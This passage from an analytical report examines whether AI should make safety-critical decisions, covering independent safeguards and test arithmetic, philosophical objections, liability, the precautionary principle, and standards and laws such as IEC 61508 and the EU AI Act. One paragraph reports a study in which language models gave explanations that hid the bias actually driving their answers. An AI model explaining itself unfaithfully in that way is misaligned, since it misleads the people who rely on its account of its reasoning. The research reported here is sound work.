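Winther and Fredriksen think this is often feasible, but only if the plant changes slowly enough to leave time for the switch.

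Adding a safeguard makes a strict safety limit much easier to test. Suppose people will tolerate one accident in a million hours. Showing with 99 percent confidence that an AI meets this limit by itself would take 4.6 million hours without a failure. But if the AI drives the plant toward danger less than once in 1,000 hours, and the safeguard fails less than once in every 1,000 times it has to act, multiplying the two rates gives less than one accident in a million hours. Testers can establish each rate with 99 percent confidence, using 4,600 trouble-free hours for the first, or about six months with one machine, and 4,600 simulated emergencies for the second.

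The emergencies must resemble those the AI would cause, and the AI and the safeguard must not share a weakness. If both rely on the same pressure gauge, and it sticks and causes an accident once every 100,000 hours, that fault alone puts the accident rate at ten times the limit. The Therac-20's separate circuits protected patients because they didn't depend on the faulty software.

The safety argument also doesn't depend on how the AI works inside, so engineers can retrain it, or even let it keep learning while in use, without redoing the argument.

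### When there is no safe state

A simple safeguard needs something easy to measure that reveals danger, and something safe to do about it. Many machines offer both.

| What the AI controls | Sign of danger | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| A boiler | Pressure above a limit | Open a relief valve |
| A train | Speed above a limit | Brake |
| A drug pump | Dose above a limit | Stop the pump, for most drugs |
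| An airliner | Speed or angle outside its limits | Hand over to a simpler controller, since it can't stop |
| A diagnosis | None that a simple device can measure | None that suits every patient |

A limit catches only the errors that cross it. Suppose a prescribing program makes 100 dangerous errors, of which 20 are doses above the maximum and 80 are permitted doses of the wrong drug. Even a dose limit that works perfectly will stop only the 20 excessive doses, so *m* is 80 percent for this program.

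Winther and Fredriksen suggest that, in a car, an AI could keep cruise control smooth while radar or laser sensors and a few simple rules prevent collisions. This is sensible for avoiding the car in front. It's less convincing for a child on the sidewalk who may be about to run into the road, because recognizing that danger itself requires AI, and they concede that AI may be the only realistic option for autonomous driving. Stopping isn't always safe either. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's stopped cars blocked intersections.

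Bainbridge gave a rule for handling failures in automated processes. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, no person can respond in time, so the automatic response must be reliable whatever it costs. If engineers can't make it reliable, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process at all. This rule supports a ban on AI systems that can do intolerable harm before any reliable check can act, which is narrower than the ban most critics of AI ask for.

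Diagnosis is usually slower than that, but a device that could tell whether a diagnosis was wrong would need to know the right one, so it would be as complicated as the AI and as hard to trust. There is also no safe state to fall back on. Sending every patient home would kill some of them, and sending every patient to the emergency department would fill it with people who have colds. Referring doubtful cases to a doctor comes closest to a safe response, but it relies on a person to recognize which cases are doubtful.

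Simple rules can still catch some of the errors. A fixed rule could send anyone still wheezing after several uses of an inhaler to the emergency department, whatever the chatbot advises. That rule would have caught the asthma case that ChatGPT Health got wrong in early 2026. Doctors could write such rules for strokes, overdoses and other emergencies they know well, but not for dangers nobody has anticipated.

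## What reasons are given besides unreliability?

Some critics would object even to a program that always picked the right drug, because they think people should make certain decisions however well a machine could make them. Others want somebody to be accountable for each decision, or to give reasons that the patient can challenge. The precautionary principle applies instead when nobody knows how often the program fails.

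### Weizenbaum: tasks that computers should not have

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was disturbed by how much people read into ELIZA, a simple program he wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that nobody should give computers certain tasks, such as the work of judges and psychiatrists, even if computers can do them. He allowed that a computer might reach correct decisions in such work, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted by the philosopher James Moor in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, 1979).

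In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum repeated that he saw no limit to how intelligent a computer could become. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns because it doesn't learn about the world the way people do. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that cutting into the brain also "cures" some mental disorders. He feared that a machine therapist would lead patients to see themselves as objects.

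Researchers can partly test that fear. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College reported a randomized trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults. Users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list, and users rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist. People who had come to feel like objects would probably not have answered that way. But Weizenbaum also worried about how machine therapy would change a whole culture's idea of a human being, and a trial of a few weeks can't measure that.

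Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, condensed Weizenbaum's argument in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In Buchanan's summary, Weizenbaum holds that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because language can't capture some of human experience. Weizenbaum concludes that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. Buchanan replied that people sometimes want anonymous treatment, as when they vote. He also warned that, taken to extremes, the argument implies that the worst human decision maker is better than the best program.

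The argument is most convincing when a person, such as a dying patient, needs another person's understanding as well as a correct answer. It is much less convincing when a doctor is choosing between two antibiotics.

In a recent version of this argument, DeVita's *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* imagines a pileup that sends more injured people to a hospital than its staff can treat. Doctors must weigh injuries and resources together with what they owe each patient. DeVita argues that they learn to do this by living among other people, and that the mixture of facts and morals is too complex to compute. But paramedics already sort the victims of large accidents with simple checklists. One of these, START, checks whether victims can walk, how fast they breathe, whether they have a good pulse and whether they can follow instructions. A program could easily apply those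 rules. Deciding who should come first is a harder, moral question, but the people who wrote the checklist settled much of it in advance.

*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, an essay from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that a computer without feelings can have only superficial moral knowledge, since people know that torture is wrong partly because they have felt pain. The essay adds that the problem is not that computers will make morally worse decisions. If that is right, a patient who would get the same treatment whether a person or a computer decided needs a further reason to insist on a human decision.

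### Moor: competence first, values for people

Moor thought Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from abroad may be an outsider in a village and still make better medical decisions than anyone who lives there, and a computer that will never have an infection may be very good at treating one. Moor held that judging how well a computer decides requires evidence, and that the type of evidence depends on the decision.

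Some decisions have clear standards, so if a gambler regularly picks winning horses, nobody needs to hear the reasons. When the standards are fuzzy, as in grading an essay, there is no clear record of right and wrong answers, so an evaluator has to look at the reasons. Moor's medical example was MYCIN, a 1970s program with more than 200 rules that advised doctors on antibiotics and could explain its advice. Experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 percent of cases.

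Moor then considered three rules for limiting computers and rejected them all:

- *Computers should never make a decision that people want to make.* If a computer diagnosed disease far better than doctors, the lives saved would matter more than anyone's wish to decide.
- *Computers should never make a decision that people make better.* Some work is so dull or dangerous that it may be worth accepting slightly worse decisions to spare people from it.
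- *Computers should never make a decision that people cannot override.* Suppose computers drove far more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people took over. It could then be right to stop them from taking over.

He would forbid computers outright only from deciding basic goals and values, such as whether to promote human life and reduce suffering. He also thought people remain responsible for asking how a computer's competence has been demonstrated and why it should decide in a particular situation. He expected economic pressure to discourage them from asking.

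Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that values can't be reserved for people, because they are intertwined with the way computers make decisions. Suppose, for example, that a medical screening program estimates each patient's chance of having cancer. Its designers consider a missed cancer *k* times as bad as a false alarm, a judgment that medical facts alone don't settle. The program should then raise the alarm whenever the chance is above 1/(*k* + 1), which is 1 percent if *k* is 99 and 10 percent if *k* is 9.

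Moor could answer that doctors and patients should choose *k* and let the program do the rest. That works when designers know which number to ask about. But a program that learns from past decisions can learn thousands of trade-offs nobody chose, including some that the people who made those decisions would be ashamed of. Moor's limit is still a good one, but keeping to it requires testing as well as a rule.

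### When nobody can fairly take the blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that it would be unfair to blame either the manufacturer or the operator for harm done by a machine that learns. A person deserves blame only for what they could control, and the manufacturer can't predict what the machine will learn, nor can the operator predict what it will do. With other machines, people usually blame the operator if the machine worked as the manual describes, and the manufacturer if it did not.

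One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms. If the program wrongly diagnoses a healthy woman with cancer, the designers can say that they chose the less dangerous kind of error. A human expert could not have checked the result, because the program is meant for places without one.

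This objection still depends on errors, since no one would need to be blamed if a program never harmed a patient. But it applies to any error rate above zero, even one that patients would tolerate. Matthias thought it unrealistic to avoid such machines and wanted morality and law to adapt. Part of his argument concerns machines that keep learning while in use, and that part applies less to a medical program that stays fixed between updates.

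In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues for prohibiting weapons that choose their own targets, because no one could fairly be held responsible if one committed a war crime. The programmers may have warned of the risk, and could not have predicted what the weapon would learn. The commander did not control its choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them, but not mature enough to take the blame themselves.

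Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, use the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. If a child soldier kills civilians, most people would blame the officer who sent the child to fight. They also imagine a driver with epilepsy who knows a seizure is possible, drives anyway and hits a cyclist while having one. The driver has no control during the seizure but is still responsible because they knowingly took the risk. In the same way, people who choose to use an AI can be held responsible for the kinds of harm they could have foreseen, even if they couldn't predict the particular case. A responsibility gap remains only for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

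This reply seems right about people who knowingly take risks, but Lauwaert and Oimann apply it too widely. They treat the occupant of a driverless car as an obvious person to blame. That might be fair to an owner who ignores warnings, but a passenger in a driverless taxi has no more control than a passenger on a bus. The company that put the taxi on the road chose the risk and knows far more about it.

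They also doubt that a gap in responsibility would matter much, because engineers can prevent a repeat by repairing the program, and a funeral can honor a victim without anyone being punished. The point about repairs is good, but a funeral is a poor substitute for an explanation, and Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

### Assigning liability in advance

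Courts can make someone pay for harm without deciding that they deserve blame. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares AI to a dog, which can injure people but can't be liable for it. Under strict liability, a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution must still compensate people injured by its defective product. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that the European Union applies strict liability to AI products released on or after December 9, 2026. A court could instead treat an AI like an employee, whose employer is liable for mistakes made at work.

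Rules that make companies pay for the harm their products cause also give them a financial reason to make those products safer. Suppose a company must pay $1 million whenever its program seriously harms a patient, which happens once in 10,000 prescriptions. Harm then costs the company an average of $100 per prescription, so it saves money by adding any check that halves the rate of harm for less than $50 per prescription.

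Governments can compensate people even when nobody did anything wrong. Since 1988, the United States has used a small tax on each dose of certain vaccines to fund payments to people injured by them. A similar tax on AI prescriptions could compensate patients whose injuries nobody could have foreseen, the part of the responsibility gap that Lauwaert and Oimann leave open. For war, Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do.

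These arrangements can leave victims bearing part of the AI's share of the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* examines how mock jurors reassign that share. Suppose they assign 50 percent of the blame to the AI, 30 percent to the company that used it and 20 percent to the victim. If the AI counts as the company's employee, the company should pay for 80 percent of the harm. But if jurors divide the AI's share between the company and the victim in proportion to their own shares, the company pays for only 60 percent and the victim bears the other 40. In many American states, a victim who bears more than half the blame gets no compensation.

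A company may also be unable to pay if one fault injures a million patients. Lawmakers could require insurance, but insurers may refuse to cover so large a loss or charge so much that the product becomes uneconomic, and either response would be a useful warning about the product.

Gershenson objects that nobody knows who is responsible for an AI's errors. Legislators can settle who is liable, so the objection is a good reason to do that before AI starts prescribing, but a weak reason never to let it prescribe. Legislators can't supply a person who deserves the blame, though, and some victims care more about that than about money.

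### Reasons and appeals

Weizenbaum's *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), which predates his book, describes large military and government programs that teams had patched together over years until nobody understood them. He thought this left people with no basis for challenging "what the machine says". By contrast, when his father ended arguments with "it is written", Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree.

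People who lose a benefit or stay in prison because of a decision can use the reasons for it to look for mistakes, such as a wrong date or someone else's record, and to judge whether the rule itself is fair. The Robodebt tribunal could reject income averaging partly because anyone could follow the arithmetic. If a neural network had produced the debts, the tribunal might have had no stated method to reject, though it could still have worked out from the payslips what each person owed.

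Human decisions often fall short of this standard too. Juries in American and English criminal trials give no reasons for their verdicts. People who do give reasons may be wrong about them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but none of them mentioned position when asked why they chose it.

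Language models can make a similar mistake. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. Those models are now old, but the experiment is a good reason not to assume a fluent explanation accurately describes how a model reached its answer.

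An appeal can work even if nobody knows what caused the first decision. The person who hears it needs the facts of the case, a rule to apply and the power to change the outcome. Suppose an agency lets AI make 100,000 benefit decisions a year, 2 percent of claimants appeal, and each appeal takes an official three hours. The appeals would take 6,000 hours a year, which is about four people's work. These officials should also be more alert than reviewers who must sign off on every decision, since they mostly see cases where someone has pointed out a possible mistake.

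But people can appeal only if they know something is wrong. A patient who gets the wrong drug may blame the illness. An appeal also comes too late for a decision that takes effect within seconds, such as when to brake. For such decisions the record matters more, as it does for Moor's gambler. The claim to reasons and an appeal is strongest for slow decisions with fuzzy standards, such as parole or the custody of a child. Even there, it supports access to a human decision maker with real power, but not a ban on AI.

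### Choosing when the failure rate is unknown

Weizenbaum also wanted researchers to give up projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". Buchanan objected that this description would cover almost any worthwhile research on energy, communication or transportation. People have since had the same dispute about the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting before scientists are sure how dangerous something is.

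The weaker versions of the precautionary principle are hard to disagree with. For example, the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that a lack of full certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to do something new to prove that it is safe.

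The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave a precise version of the precautionary principle in 2006, adapting ideas from John Rawls. The rule, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst realistic outcome is least bad. Because the rule ignores how likely the outcomes are, Gardiner would use it only when decision makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face a realistic risk of an unacceptable outcome from the other options.

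Nassim Taleb and colleagues (2014) defend a stricter rule for a narrower class of dangers. They argue that averages mislead people about ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. A bet that triples your money 90 percent of the time and otherwise takes all of it multiplies your money by 2.7 on average. But if you stake everything 50 times in a row, you have about a 99.5 percent chance of ending with nothing. As with failure-free runs in testing, the chance of surviving every round shrinks toward zero with more rounds. A civilization that accepts a one in 1,000 chance each year of destroying itself has about a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 5,000.

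Taleb and colleagues would not weigh benefits against the risk of harm that could spread through a whole system and be irreversible, such as the extinction of humanity. They would restrict genetically modified crops on these grounds, but they leave nuclear power to ordinary comparisons of costs and benefits because its accidents are more local.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the danger not shrinking quickly. If the yearly chance of ruin started at one in 1,000 and halved every year, the chance of ruin ever happening would stay below two in 1,000. The argument is also no help when refusing a technology carries its own risk of ruin.

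The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a broader version of that last objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Strict testing of new drugs keeps harmful ones off the market, but some people die waiting for good ones. A principle that forbids any step with a risk of serious harm would therefore forbid both approving a drug and delaying it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, especially familiar ones. But he accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, if the precautions don't cost too much, so his position is closer to Taleb's than their rhetoric suggests.

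### An AI that prescribes where there is no doctor

Imagine a group of villages with no doctor, where 10,000 people a year get a serious infection and 200 of them die. A health ministry could give the villages a program that prescribes drugs, but nobody knows whether it has a hidden fault.

| Choice | Deaths per year if the program works | Deaths per year if it has a hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| Use the program | 80 | 400 |
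| Don't use it | 200 | 200 |

Under maximin, the ministry should refuse the program, because the worst case is 400 deaths a year with it and 200 without it. Sunstein objects that refusing would mean 120 more deaths a year if the program works. The program saves lives on average if the chance that it works is above 62.5 percent, since 0.625 × 80 + 0.375 × 400 = 200. Gardiner's conditions for using maximin also aren't met, because the ministry ought to care about saving an extra 120 lives a year. It therefore shouldn't use maximin even if it has no idea of the probabilities.

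Taleb's rule doesn't forbid the program either, because even 400 deaths a year in some villages would be a local disaster that the ministry could stop. Antibiotics are an exception. If a program used in many countries prescribed them too freely, it could help bacteria become resistant, and resistant bacteria spread across borders and are very hard to get rid of. The ministry could deal with most of this danger by barring the program from prescribing the antibiotics that doctors reserve for resistant infections.

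The ministry can also start small. In a one-year trial with 1,000 patients, it should expect about 8 deaths if the program works and 40 if it doesn't, compared with 20 without the program. That difference is large enough that the ministry would very probably learn whether the program works. At worst, the trial causes about 20 extra deaths. If the program works, it saves 12 lives during the trial and 120 in the next year, when everyone can use it. Counting only those two years, the trial is worthwhile if the program has more than about a 13 percent chance of working.

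A one-year trial would miss slow harms, such as growing resistance, and faults that appear only when a new disease arrives. The villagers would also bear the risk while the developer gained a tested product. The ministry should therefore ask for the villagers' consent and make the developer pay for injuries. Some villagers may still refuse to take medicine from a machine, and the trial gives the ministry no reason to force them to.

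## Which standards and laws advise against AI or limit it?

Few written rules ban AI from safety-critical decisions. Most discourage it, require a person to decide, or allow it once someone has shown that it works well enough. The most explicit advice against AI is one line in a table for software engineers.

### One line in IEC 61508

Part 3 of the standard IEC 61508, which covers software, includes a table that grades techniques for designing a program's overall structure at each safety integrity level (SIL). According to *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020), the 2010 edition marks "Artificial intelligence / fault correction" as NR, "not recommended", at SIL 2 to 4. The table has no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1, the least strict level.

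Fault correction means repairing or working around a fault while the system is running. For example, if a temperature sensor in a chemical plant breaks, an AI could correct the fault by estimating the missing temperature so that the control program can carry on. Reading working sensors to decide when to shut down the plant is a different job, which the entry doesn't mention.

Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, think the objection was to unpredictability. A control system that rearranges itself after a fault is hard to predict, and the next entry in the table, dynamic reconfiguration, has the same mark. Braband and Schäbe argue that AI used as the control function itself is a feature of the system, not a reaction to a fault.

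Surprisingly, Part 7 of the standard, which explains the techniques, describes AI as a "very efficient" way to support fault correction and maintenance, because its rules might come directly from the specification and engineers could check them against it. That reasoning fits the rule-based programs of Parnas's day, but machine learning usually has no such specification, so the committee was probably not thinking of neural networks.

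"Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban. Engineers who use such a technique should write down their reasons when they plan the safety work, and get the agreement of the assessor who checks that work. According to Omron, which makes industrial controls, the hardware part of the standard similarly requires detailed reasons. Still, an assessor may be hard to persuade. In 2020, Braband and Schäbe knew of no complete, published safety argument for any use of AI.

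### Why many engineers read the line more broadly

In *Functional safety*, Lundteigen (2026) tells engineering students in Norway that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI. In the blog post *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the chip maker Analog Devices interprets the entry as advice against any use of AI above SIL 1, and gives complexity as a main objection.

Both go beyond the wording, but they have a reason. Another table in Part 3 lists properties that safety software should have, and Lundteigen explains why AI makes four of them hard to achieve:

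- *A correct specification.* Developers specify a learned program only indirectly, through its training data.
- *Freedom from design faults.* Nobody can review a trained network line by line as they would ordinary code.
- *Simplicity.* Safety programs are supposed to be simple enough for engineers to verify completely.
- *Predictable behavior.* A program may do something unexpected if its training data were incomplete.

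These objections apply at least as strongly to a network that decides when to shut down a plant as to one that fills in for a broken sensor. So although the broad reading doesn't fit the committee's wording well, it is a good explanation of why the committee would have objected to machine learning. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) interprets the entry narrowly but reaches much the same conclusion, because developers fit machine learning programs to a finite set of examples and the standard's other requirements don't allow for that.

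*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) describes the standards for railways, process plants and machinery as equally strict, and those for nuclear plants and aircraft as banning AI from the most critical software. The aircraft standards do this indirectly, by requiring engineers to trace code back to written requirements, which they can't do for the weights in a neural network. The main standard for cars, ISO 26262, didn't mention AI. *Foreseeing the Impact* takes this to mean that AI is allowed, while the engineer at Analog Devices thought that carmakers should then fall back on IEC 61508. Carmakers were already using AI widely by then.

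The European railway standard EN 50716 explicitly advises against machine learning in safety functions. Some readers thought this also covered programmers' tools. A draft amendment from April 2026, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, would clarify that this advice concerns software that runs in the railway system. Programmers could use AI to draft code or choose tests if they checked its output and recorded the tool's version. For safety functions, the committee shares Boiten's worry that testers can't easily show how much of a machine-learned program they have tested.

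### Engineers once said the same about software

Until the 1980s, engineers built emergency shutdown systems from electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety specialists doubted that anyone should use them for this. According to Lundteigen, they argued that software was less transparent than wiring and harder to verify, that its faults could stay hidden for years, and that people could change it too easily. IEC 61508 first came out in 1998, after years of work on how to use such controllers safely. Programmable controllers are now normal in shutdown systems.

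That history is a good argument for ruling AI out for now rather than permanently. But engineers made controllers acceptable partly by restricting what programmers could do with them. In one ABB controller that Lundteigen describes, programmers may not use loops when they write safety functions in one of the languages. Restricting a large neural network in this way would remove most of what makes it useful, so AI will probably need a different kind of evidence of safety.

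Braband and Schäbe suggest treating an AI's errors like random hardware failures and giving them a share of the system's allowed failure rate. If a shutdown system may fail on at most 1 percent of demands and its hardware fails on 0.4 percent, the AI may fail on up to 0.6 percent. Testers need about 500 demands without a failure to show this with 95 percent confidence. Braband and Schäbe also propose that the assessor analyze the model itself, because companies find it hard to accumulate enough failure-free hours for the stricter targets. Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021), in *AI at work*, call such probabilistic limits both controversial and promising.

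*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes replacing the tables of approved techniques with an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. This suits AI because no fixed list of techniques is enough for every network. It also depends heavily on a skeptical reader, because a safety analysis can contain impressive numbers that nobody has justified, as AECL's analysis of the Therac-25 did.

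### Sorting the uses of AI

In January 2024 ISO/IEC published the technical report TR 5469, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. It classifies AI in two ways. The first is by usage level, which depends on what the AI can do to a safety function. The examples here imagine a factory press:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with power to decide | Stops the press when it recognizes a hand |
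| A2 | Part of the safety system, without power to decide | Warns a technician that a sensor is wearing out |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | Drafts code or tests for the emergency stop |
| C | Outside the safety system, but could affect it indirectly | Runs the press, and so affects how often it has to stop |
| D | Outside the safety system and unable to affect it | Forecasts how many parts customers will order |

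The second classification is by technology. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing safety standards. For class II those standards are not enough, but engineers can fill the gaps with other methods. For class III nobody yet knows suitable methods. The tiny braking network that engineers could check with simple arithmetic might belong in class I, while a large language model probably belongs in class III.

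*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the scheme to a program that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, so that operators know where the danger is. The designers put the AI at level D because a separate emergency shutdown system uses conventional logic and the AI can't interfere with it.

The example also reveals a weakness, because an operator who trusts a wrong prediction could walk into the gas even though the shutdown system works. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article by two German workplace-safety researchers about a draft of the report, objects that the usage levels don't account for how dangerous the whole system is. It also says the technology classes are circular, because they depend on whether safety standards can deal with a technology, and the report was written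 because the standards didn't deal with AI.

The first objection is serious, and engineers should answer it with a separate risk analysis. The second is less damaging, because a class depends on what people can currently show about a technology. A network can move from class III to class II when somebody finds a way to check it. A class is therefore a reasonable way to express the claim that nobody can show a system is reliable enough.

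### The new rules in late 2026

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will turn guidance into requirements. Its first part will cover the same uses of AI as TR 5469, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The comment period for the third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, and ISO/IEC lists that part as a committee draft. In October, the designers of the hydrogen program still described the standard as under development.

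IEC is also replacing the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. Voting on the new Parts 1 and 3 closed on November 13, 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The draft of Part 1 (BSI, *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*) covers class I technology, and class II if engineers also meet the requirements of TS 22440. It excludes class III, but engineers can still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs it.

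If the final text keeps this wording, engineers will have to show which class a neural network belongs to, instead of guessing what a line about fault correction means for it. But the route for class II depends on a document that is still a draft, and neither document settles how much testing is enough. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) calls that question "quite open". The safety consultant who wrote it would consider the subject ready at about the time somebody makes a reliable app for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

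The IET, a British engineering institution, advises engineers in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) to take a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is real. It asks them to find other safety arguments where the conventional ones don't work, but doesn't tell them to avoid AI.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. EASA sorts AI by how much authority people keep. At level 1 the AI assists a person, for example by pointing out the runway to a pilot. At level 2 the two work as a team, and the AI may carry out some actions while the person supervises. At level 3 the AI acts largely or entirely by itself, as it would in an airliner without pilots. The proposal covers machine learning at levels 1 and 2 and leaves level 3 for later.

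Engineers can't trace a neural network's weights to written requirements, so EASA wants them to apply similar rigor to the data. They must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test it on data not used in training. For example, if developers claim that a program can recognize runways at night and in snow, they need enough pictures of snowy runways at night, or they have to narrow the claim.

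This is a sensible replacement for part of the missing specification, but it can't guarantee that the developers thought of every condition that matters. EASA seems to recognize this limit. In a 2024 concept paper, it expected to keep machine learning out of software in the two strictest assurance grades, where a failure could kill people, and to reconsider once engineers had more experience.

### Therapy in Illinois

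In August 2025, the governor of Illinois signed a law that forbids anyone to offer therapy by AI and allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They can use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they may not let it talk to clients as a therapist, make therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. A professional must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

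State officials said the law would protect patients from unqualified AI products and protect therapists' jobs. Only the first reason concerns reliability, and the law sets no standard that a program could meet to become qualified. A chatbot that did as well as a human therapist in a large trial would still be illegal as a therapist. The encouraging Therabot results make such a chatbot plausible, but they are too limited to prove that one exists.

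The law may also fail to address much of what worries its supporters, because people can still confide in a general chatbot that nobody advertises as therapy. If the ban removes specialized products that psychologists have tested, some users will probably turn to general ones. But the law does protect people in distress by stopping companies from selling untested programs as therapists in Illinois.

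### Denials of care in California

Under California's *Physicians Make Decisions Act*, in force since January 2025, AI used by health insurers may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified clinician must make that decision after considering the patient's own records and circumstances. Insurers must also periodically review how well their software performs.

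The law allows a program to approve care by itself. This makes sense because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, though some unnecessary treatments are dangerous, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. Following the rule needn't be expensive. If an insurer gets 100,000 requests a year and its program approves 85,000 of them, clinicians who spend ten minutes on each of the other 15,000 need 2,500 hours, which is less than two full-time clinicians work in a year.

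How well the law works depends on how carefully the clinicians review each case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months after a computer system flagged them. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to the report. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken more than 50,000 hours. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of its process.

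### Prescriptions in Utah

Other lawmakers want to give AI more authority. The *Healthy Technology Act*, the US bill that would let AI prescribe drugs, lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027. It sets no acceptable error rate, so the regulators who authorize a program would have to choose one.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company while it tests a product. In January 2026, without waiting for Congress, the state announced such an agreement with Doctronic. Patients answer questions about their health, and the company's program renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding addictive painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the program could issue renewals in that class on its own.

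If the doctors find no error in 250 renewals, the error rate in that class is below 1.2 percent with 95 percent confidence, by the 3/*n* rule. That is weak evidence for a program that might issue hundreds of thousands of renewals, so the later spot checks matter more than the first stage.

The best-known performance figure predates the trial. Doctronic told regulators that its treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases, or all but four. With a sample that small, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 1.8 percent. The trial also involves a different task, renewing prescriptions, which should be easier than treating a new complaint because a doctor has already chosen the drug. The main danger is that something has changed since then, such as the patient's kidney function, and that the patient doesn't know or doesn't mention it. A useful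 report on the trial would therefore compare the number of patients who came to harm after a Doctronic renewal with the number who did after a doctor renewed the same drugs.

Even so, the trial is better designed than a simple permission or ban. It covers drugs that patients already take, it starts with human review, and the state can end it. Nolla's acne trial has similar stages. The results could change minds on both sides if Utah publishes them in enough detail.

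### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a short list of practices, such as manipulating people in harmful ways and some kinds of social scoring. It permits most other uses but sets conditions on those it classifies as high-risk.

A use can be high-risk if the AI is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as lifts and many medical devices do, or is such a product itself. It can also be high-risk if its purpose is on a separate list, which includes controlling power and water supplies, deciding who gets public benefits, and sorting emergency patients by urgency.

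Developers of high-risk AI must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep technical records and logs, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. They must also design it so that people can oversee it, and the Act mentions automation bias. They must reduce the remaining risk until they can judge it acceptable, which means *p* must be below *t*, but the Act gives no number for *t*. Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. For most purposes on the separate list, including emergency triage, developers can assess their own systems, so the quality of the evidence will depend on how closely the authorities check it.

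These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Engineers need much longer to agree on what counts as evidence of safety than legislators need to require it. Meanwhile, older laws still apply, so a company that sells a diagnostic program in Europe already has to satisfy the rules on medical devices.

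### What the rules do, and on what grounds

| Rule | What it does | Does it rest on reliability? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Discourages AI for fault correction at SIL 2 to 4 | Yes, mainly because AI is hard to predict and check |
| Drafts of TS 22440 and the new IEC 61508 | Require evidence | Yes |
| EASA's proposal | Requires evidence and keeps a person involved | Mostly |
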